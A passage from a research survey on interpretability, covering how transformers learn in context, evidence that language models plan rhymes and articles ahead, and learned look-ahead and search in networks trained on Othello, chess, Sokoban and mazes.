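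The difference affects what the model writes. The team gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". The model put 49% on the start of the French translation and 2% on "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from different formats:

| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector: largest effect | Concept vector: largest effect |
|---|---|---|
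| English | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| French | start of a French antonym up 31 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The concept vectors come from a different set of heads, which the team chose because their outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. The model therefore has a fairly general representation of "antonym". But these heads had little effect in the patching tests that identify function vector heads, and concept vectors did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The model's answers depend mostly on a more specific representation, closer to "give an antonym in multiple-choice format". However, patching from one format to another identified the same function vector heads, so the model seems to use the same heads for different formats, with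 the vectors they output changing between formats.

### Four strategies in one small transformer

Large models are too complicated for anyone to trace how all these mechanisms arise. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a two-layer transformer that develops both copying and task vectors. They trained it on sequences from K Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a fixed table of the probabilities of moving between them.

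Suppose the network has seen A B A B A C A. It could predict the next state in four ways. Counting single states gives A the highest probability, because four of the seven states are A. Counting pairs gives B a probability of 2/3, because B followed A twice and C followed it once. Both methods generalise to chains the network has never seen. The other two methods use single states or pairs to identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence, then look up that chain's probabilities in the network's weights. The researchers call this memorising, although the sequence can be new.

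By ablating one connection at a time, the team found a separate subcircuit for each strategy:

| | Single states | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalising** | The first attention layer averages the states so far, and an MLP converts the frequencies into a prediction. | An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed. |
| **Memorising** | The first attention layer averages the states, and the MLPs combine the result with the current state to retrieve a stored chain. | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the last MLP decodes the average together with the current state. |

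The average in the last of these circuits is a task vector. When the team patched the vector from a sequence generated by chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted the next state from B's table. Patching had a similar effect in the memorising circuit for single states.

### Why generalisation can appear and then vanish

However many chains it was trained on, the network first learned to count single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then started to memorise them, at first using single states and then gradually using pairs. With more than about 94, it abruptly learned the induction circuit and could predict unfamiliar chains. If there were also fewer than about 7,000, this ability later faded as the network memorised its training chains.

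The threshold at 94 comes from a race. The time the induction circuit takes to form hardly depends on K, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture of two subcircuits' predictions:

p = θ p₁ + (1 − θ) p₂

Training moves θ towards whichever subcircuit currently predicts better. Each subcircuit also receives a learning signal proportional to its share of the mixture, so the better one keeps improving while the other stalls. With K at 94, runs that differed only in their random initialisation either generalised early or never did.

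The team tested this explanation by changing how fast the model learned the induction circuit and how fast it memorised. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorising, raised it tenfold.

The induction circuit forms abruptly because its two halves are useful mainly in combination. One head copies the previous state, and a later head matches against that copy. Early training therefore does little to strengthen either half. The team found two weak statistical patterns that start both halves forming. One is that these chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state before the current one, which makes looking one step back slightly useful.

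Generalisation later vanishes because the training sequences come only from the K chains. Recognising one of 500 known chains takes fewer observations than estimating its whole table, so a network that has memorised the chains predicts the training sequences better, and with enough training the network does memorise them. In the modular addition network, the memorising and general methods both eventually answered the training sums correctly, so weight decay could favour the general one.

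Memorising apparently becomes impossible beyond about 7,000 chains. The team estimated this limit by extrapolating from how much longer the induction circuit lasted as K increased. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. The bottleneck seems to be the last MLP, which has to turn task vectors into probabilities. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from that MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten.

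The task vector circuit can also generalise. With enough chains and a large enough vector, the simplified model predicted unseen chains nearly as well as the best possible method, although it had no induction circuit.

### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, had proposed a more abstract account of the same switch. A memorising strategy fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. They treat training as a gradual accumulation of evidence that has to overcome a bias towards simplicity:

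log(odds of memorising) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much memorising lowers the error on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much complexity it adds. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. To match the behaviour of trained networks, they fitted α, γ and a constant that scales complexity.

Early in training, the ΔC term is larger, so the network uses the general strategy. It switches when the two terms are equal. With made-up values of α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and ΔC = 20, this happens after 40,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles ΔC to 40, it happens after 160,000 steps. The formula therefore predicts that generalisation lasts disproportionately longer as the number of tasks grows, and the networks mostly behaved this way.

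The team tested the account on three tasks: guessing the contents of urns, linear regression and classification. In all three, the share of memorising that the account predicted correlated at 0.98 or above with the networks' behaviour. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, as if their penalty for complexity were smaller.

This success comes from predicting outputs, so it doesn't establish that a network weighs anything internally. The account also leaves out how fast each circuit learns, which Gibson and colleagues' experiment shows to be important. Slowing one circuit's learning moved the boundary between the strategies without changing how well the finished strategies fit or how complex they are. The formula could accommodate this only through its fitted constants.

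### One procedure or several?

Trained transformers contain some general procedures. An induction head applies the same rule to any repeated sequence, and function vector heads serve many tasks. But no single procedure accounts for all in-context learning, even in a two-layer network. Different strategies compete during training, and the variety of the training data partly determines which one prevails. A language model sees some tasks, such as translation into French, very often and a huge number of others rarely, so it very likely both recognises familiar tasks and works out unfamiliar patterns from the prompt.

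Of these mechanisms, task vectors most resemble a changeable objective, because replacing one changes what the later layers do. But like a filter head's query, a task vector comes from the prompt and specifies an operation, not a standard of success. The possible changes are also limited. In Gibson and colleagues' memorising network, a new vector can make the network predict a different chain that it has stored, but not one that it never learned.

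## Do language models plan what they will write?

If a system pursues a goal, a later result should influence what it does now. In writing, for example, a poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" has to choose the earlier words so that "rabbit" makes sense there. A language model might do the same, or it might improvise, choosing each word to suit the text so far and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

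A language model could plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time, because attention lets a vector at the end of one line influence every word of the next.

### Decoding a future word is not proof of a plan

Several groups have trained probes that predict, from a model's current activations, what it will write much later. Hanna and Ameisen checked whether one result of this kind reflected a plan. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first.

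The team then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations contained a plan, the model should have switched to that animal. It switched less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. One introduced "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would have fitted a cat just as well.

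*Before the Choice* (2026) gives other reasons why a probe may find future options in a model's activations even if the model has no plan. The activations may encode how things in the model's environment relate to each other, or the probe may have learned to work out the answer itself. For example, if the activations encode a map, a probe could learn to find routes on it that the model never considered.

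Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by two causal conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word or concept causes the model to write it, with at least one other token in between. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the planned one. For example, a model might continue "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". If it already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", it is planning forward. But it is probably not planning backward, because it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

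### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions because it depends on the next word, which hasn't been written yet. For example, a good completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects.

Every model wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that required it. This is weak evidence of planning, because "a" is much more common than "an" and the two smallest models always wrote it. Only the largest model also wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights wrote "an" in those cases less often than the largest model but more often than the two smallest.

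In attribution graphs of the largest model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and they appear to activate features that promote "an". To test this, the team set these planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Where "an" was correct, zeroing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a", the models' default. Boosting random features didn't help.

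Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so these models have some of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

The "accountant" features seem to raise the score of "an" mostly through other features, rather than directly through a chance similarity between the two vectors. When the team held all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. The model could also be treating "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is less plausible for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. Features for "1" promoted "is" in this task too. Models with fewer than 8 billion weights often chose the wrong verb even though they could do the subtraction, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

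Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, the models had few active planning features, and no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it. In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". Replacing the planning features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word to match the new noun in up to 52% of cases.

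### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

These plans extend only a few tokens ahead. Lindsey and colleagues had already found a longer plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team had expected the model to improvise, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

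Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and also activated features for comparisons, which made the model more likely to write "like" earlier in the line.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a rabbit. When the team added features for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but did not rhyme. The same intervention at other positions did not change the final word.

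The team also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. The first line of one poem was about boxes of books. With "rabbit" added, its second line became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The words "hop and bounce" come before "rabbit", so the planned word influenced the words leading up to it.

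The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments, because Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the same plan to end with "rabbit" in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The method translates activations into sentences, so this result shows that the model represents the word in advance but not that it uses the representation.

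### A late search for a rhyme in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for similar plans in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

The circuit in the larger models worked quite differently from Haiku's. The models showed little sign of a plan when they started the second line. Towards the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Attention heads then brought forward features for its final sound, such as "-ayed", and these promoted rhyming words. Boosting the end-detecting features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon.

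To test for forward planning, the team suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different rhyme. The larger models produced the new rhyme at most about 40% of the time. This is a fairly strong effect for models that often fail to rhyme even without this intervention.

The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme, but those words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. The team removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when finishing that line, but it did so about equally often for both.

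There were hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, the largest model had features for a specific word, such as "night", before it wrote "in the night". The team boosted features like these while the models continued children's stories. In one story about a girl, this changed "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the chosen word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

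### Where models keep the rhyme

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models with up to 70 billion weights from three families, Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. The rhyming word in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted tokens that far ahead in ordinary text.

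This early information increased with model size. The probe at the line break outperformed the probe at the next token by 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model and by 38 points in the largest, which has 27 billion weights. In the other two families, the difference was clear only in the largest models.

Ma and Rui then used patching to see whether the models relied on this information. In one test, the first line ended in "fright", and they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a version that ended in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, patching at the best layer made 63% of completions rhyme with the replacement word. Patching had almost no effect in any other model. Patching the last word of the line instead redirected 86% of completions in the 70-billion-weight Llama model. So most of the models have information about the rhyme at the line break but use information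 from the word before it when they produce a rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, too, the rhyme information starts at the last word of the line. Around layer 30 of 62, patching that word stops redirecting the rhyme, and patching the line break starts to redirect it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching up to three of them had almost no effect. Patching all five, in a test that isolated the route from the last word through these heads, redirected 57% of completions, or 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break.

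The patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% figure has a confidence interval of 48 to 78%. But the same pattern appeared when Ma and Rui steered the models with vectors derived from many more prompts.

A model may carry a rhyme's sound to the line break without choosing a particular word there. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models at the line break towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between different rhymes worked better. Gemma therefore seems to plan mostly the sound, whereas Haiku planned particular words.

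### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion than the other groups. After testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, they called implicit planning (planning inside the activations) a universal mechanism. They steered each model at a single token, using the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, which fits Ma and Rui's results.

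Steering the last word is weak evidence of a plan. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its representation is much like changing the prompt. A model that improvised and checked the word at the last moment would also switch to the new rhyme.

Their test of backward planning is more informative. They took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. Any clue to the rhyme had to come from the rest of the second line. All the models completed these lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as well as they recovered the original rhyme from ordinary lines. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light"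 easy to guess.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's result, since both groups tested Qwen-3 models, but the difference may come from their methods. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model while it finished the second. The first line and the steering both push the model towards a particular rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test could detect slight preparation, even if it came only from the last word or two.

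Their analysis of Gemma-2-9B suggests that much of the preparation comes late. Two attention heads carry the rhyme into the second line, and in four examples, patching these heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect of steering. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect word choice only towards its end. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that many models prepare briefly for a rhyme, but few organise a whole line around it.

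Maar and colleagues also used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question towards the other noun made the matching article more common. This is an easier test than choosing the right article reliably, which the small Qwen-3 models couldn't do. A harder question, about how many keys are left when 4 out of 7 are lost, gave better evidence that the noun or number itself led the model to choose the earlier word. Steering Gemma-3-27B towards the answer 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered 1, so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb.

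### Planning and improvising in the same model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so this model improvised a rhyme that Haiku had represented in advance as a candidate.

They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it promoted a later token and suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token and changed at least one token in between. By this standard, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The method did not clearly classify the other 36.

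One of the 13 tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the second value is item 1. A feature that promotes "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket without writing a rule, and the program failed its test. However, the feature may not be a plan to write "1". It might represent the instruction to use the second value, which the model needs to predict that a rule should follow.

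Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had not had instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both the "2" in the right formula and a minus sign in a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign features made it produce the right formula. The comparison is rough because there were so few tasks, but it suggests that instruction tuning made the model better at choosing between plans it could already form.

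### Why planning might develop in pieces

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time rather than through a single general mechanism. The circuits for different tasks often have a similar structure, in which features for the planned word activate features for the words that should come before it. But the details differ. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. A model may learn to plan when choosing between "a" and "an" but not when writing couplets, because articles are far more common in its training text. Larger models have room for more of these circuits.

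Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. When a model learns to predict text, it always continues from the words a person wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still provides "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so a bad start affects the rest of what it writes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan.

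None of these studies tested that idea directly. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on planning rhymes, but also rhymed better. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base versions of Qwen-3 were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is".

Developers can also train a model to predict several tokens ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) reports that this training makes future tokens easier to read from the activations but eventually worsens next-token prediction, at least at the scale tested. There may therefore be a trade-off between predicting later tokens and predicting the next one.

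Size matters within a model family but can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in a way that a Llama model more than twice its size does not. Today's leading models may plan much more than any of these, but Haiku is still the only closed model with published causal evidence of a planned rhyme.

Most of the evidence that models plan is for planning a short distance ahead, as *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) points out. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) considers it unlikely that models work out an entire chain of written reasoning before they start writing it.

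### Is a planned word a goal?

Haiku's plan is retargetable to some extent. Changing the word represented at the line break makes the model write towards a new ending, usually choosing earlier words in the line to fit. In this respect, Haiku resembles the camera program in the charger example, which drives to wherever the charger appears to be.

It's less clear that Haiku compares options. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and Haiku used "habit" when the team suppressed "rabbit". But Haiku may simply use the more strongly activated word, without assessing the lines that each would produce. Board games are a better test of comparison, because researchers can check whether a network represents the moves that would follow each choice.

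A planned word is also a target for the line, which is different from a standard for judging whether the line succeeds. "Rabbit" is a good ending because it rhymes and fits the story, but researchers haven't found anything in Haiku that checks a planned word for those qualities. When they added "green", the model wrote towards it even though it didn't rhyme. A model with a strong internal standard for couplets might have gone back to a rhyming word, but the intervention may have overwhelmed any such correction, so this is only weak evidence that Haiku lacks that standard.

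The planning mechanisms in Haiku and Qwen-3 are less general than a general objective would require. The features that represent a planned word seem to be the same ones that represent that word in other contexts, and the circuits that use them vary between tasks. A collection of heuristics could produce this behaviour with rules such as "if the line will end in 'rabbit', a comparison is more likely". Those rules would respond to a word the model hasn't written yet, so describing Haiku as just matching patterns in the preceding text isn't accurate. But the planned word can be called a goal only in a narrow sense, because it guides one line and is then replaced by the next plan, if there is one.

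## Do networks trained on games and mazes search for good moves?

Unlike couplets, games and mazes have clear goals, and researchers can usually work out the best move. Studies of networks trained on them show what learned search looks like when it exists, though these networks are not general language models.

Three of them are transformers. Othello-GPT predicts legal moves in Othello, a small network finds paths through trees, and Leela plays chess. The other two are convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and apply the same small operations at every point of a grid. One pushes boxes and the other runs through mazes. The box-pushing network is also recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its activations from one step to the next.

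### A board state built from local rules

In Othello, a legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

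Probes could recover the contents of the board from the network's activations. When the team edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. But only nonlinear probes worked well, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probe itself might have computed the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) resolved this doubt by showing that a linear probe works if it labels discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. Simple vector edits along the probe's directions also control the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

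Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, an internal representation of the situation that its inputs describe. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that the network computes this representation using many local rules. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron does this regardless of whose discs they are, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

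Other neurons compute legal moves from the board. The team found 610 that each detect, almost without error, patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Ablating such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average, while ablating those in the last layer raised it by 15%, so some rules counteract others. The team's best guess was that the network uses only independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

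Commenters questioned the contrast between a collection of rules and an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and if a transformer made them all at once, they would look like unrelated rules. Updating the board move by move could take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't build on the finished board from the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, which the early layers can't read. A large set of parallel rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. One commenter suggested that the rules would still amount to an algorithm if a short recipe could generate them all. The A4 rule is some evidence against such a recipe, because the network doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board.

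### Working backwards through a tree

Othello-GPT has little need to look ahead, because it only has to predict which moves are legal. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a network on a task that requires several steps of reasoning. Each prompt lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal node and the root. The network has to write the path from the root to the goal.

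Suppose that the connections include 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5, 5→6 and 5→7, and that the goal is 6. At node 1, the network has to choose between 2 and 3, and neither connection shows which one leads to 6. It is easier to work backwards, because every node has only one parent. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and it proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position, and copies the goal to the last position.
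2. The second layer finds the connection that ends in 6 and copies its parent, 5.
3. The third layer finds the parent of 5, which is 3.
4. The fourth layer finds the parent of 3, which is 1. This is the current node, so the next step is 3.

To test this account, the team replaced a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. For paths of up to five steps, the swap hardly affected the model's predictions. The limit is five because the first layer only prepares the connections, which leaves five layers for climbing the tree.

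If the goal is further away, the network also climbs from other nodes, using other token positions in parallel, and joins the resulting pieces. When that isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that checks whether the current node's children are dead ends. The network solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The climbing method is a general algorithm that uses a representation of the goal, but it doesn't compare options, because each node has only one way up.

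### Why larger graphs are difficult

In a general graph, several connections can lead to the same node, so working backwards no longer avoids the need to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found that small transformers can learn this kind of search if they have the right training data. For every node at once, the network computes the set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer expands these sets, so the number of nodes the network can search grows exponentially with the number of layers. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and neither adding weights nor having the networks write out their reasoning solved the problem.

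Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a partial explanation. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, or 9 for two layers. The diameter is the number of steps between the two connected nodes that are furthest apart. Training on graphs within this limit teaches the exact algorithm, while larger graphs teach a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. When the team removed the larger graphs from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that the shape of the graphs also matters, with near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on sets of disconnected chains.

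Writing out the steps can compensate for a lack of layers on some tasks. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. But a model that can write out its steps won't necessarily search deeply. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) analysed what language models wrote while playing four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people, and after accounting for the breadth of their search, its depth did not help explain how well they played.

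### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single forward pass, and on its own it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Because the network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, researchers can examine what it stores at each square.

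The team selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of first move.

To test this, the team made small changes to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any of the 61 squares not directly involved averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

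One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece, such as a rook, can move between. When the team stopped these heads from carrying information away from the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do after it arrives there. A probe could also predict the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

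Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't show that Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as expected if the network compares the two. Cruz also found signs that the network represents the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

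The mechanism varies with the position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in that layer matters more in other lines. Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching could produce these results. Leela learned by imitating the results of a search program. The network may therefore contain compressed fragments of that search, like the grandmaster with one second to move in Hobbhahn and Peigné's example.

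### Correct moves that the network discards

Look-ahead can find the right move without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela would play if it skipped every layer after a given point. In some puzzles, the correct move ranks first at a middle layer but not in the final output. The team collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", nearly half of which end in checkmate.

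Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles showed the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The later layers seem to override the result in favor of safe moves. Of the solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Steering layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered the solutions to 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

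On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved. With steering, it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The steering therefore probably makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions often involve sacrifices. This makes it less certain that caution had overridden look-ahead in every recovered puzzle.

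The training objective doesn't explain the failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on these positions, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so choosing between the two by this estimate would have given the correct move. A single network can therefore contain information about how pieces move, short look-ahead and simple safety heuristics, and finding one of these doesn't show which will decide the output.

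### Plans that grow from both ends

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in program for simulating moves. The network has three layers and runs them three times before every move.

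For each square, a probe predicted which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, the predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and often changed when a route was blocked. The plans became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before moving. A transformer can't refine its plans like this within a single forward pass.

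The team then built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and, at the start of the long route, a vector pointing down it. Depending on which layer they edited, the network took the long route itself in 90 to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56 to 81%. With random vectors, these figures were 28 to 34% and 4 to 32%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network constructs its plans. Its activations form 96 grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. In 59 of these, a high value on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. The network's weights extend a path one square at a time, usually in a straight line. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along the path and erase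 it, so another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the team stopped the path channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did this to only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, and by 10.5% when they did it to the 37 non-path channels. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

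Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser, and they interpret the strength of a path as a learned measure of its value. The network is a better candidate for a mesa-optimiser than those that fit regressions in context, because it constructs alternative plans and selects between them before it acts. But path strength doesn't match the reward, because the reward falls by 0.1 with every step and path strength doesn't reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to the target sooner, and the team exploited this to make it take the longer one. It is debatable whether path strength counts as an explicitly represented objective. The aim of moving boxes to targets is also built into the weights that start the paths, so replacing that aim would require changing the planner.

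### Moving the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tried to redirect a network by editing its goal. The convolutional network had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes where it had to choose between the two.

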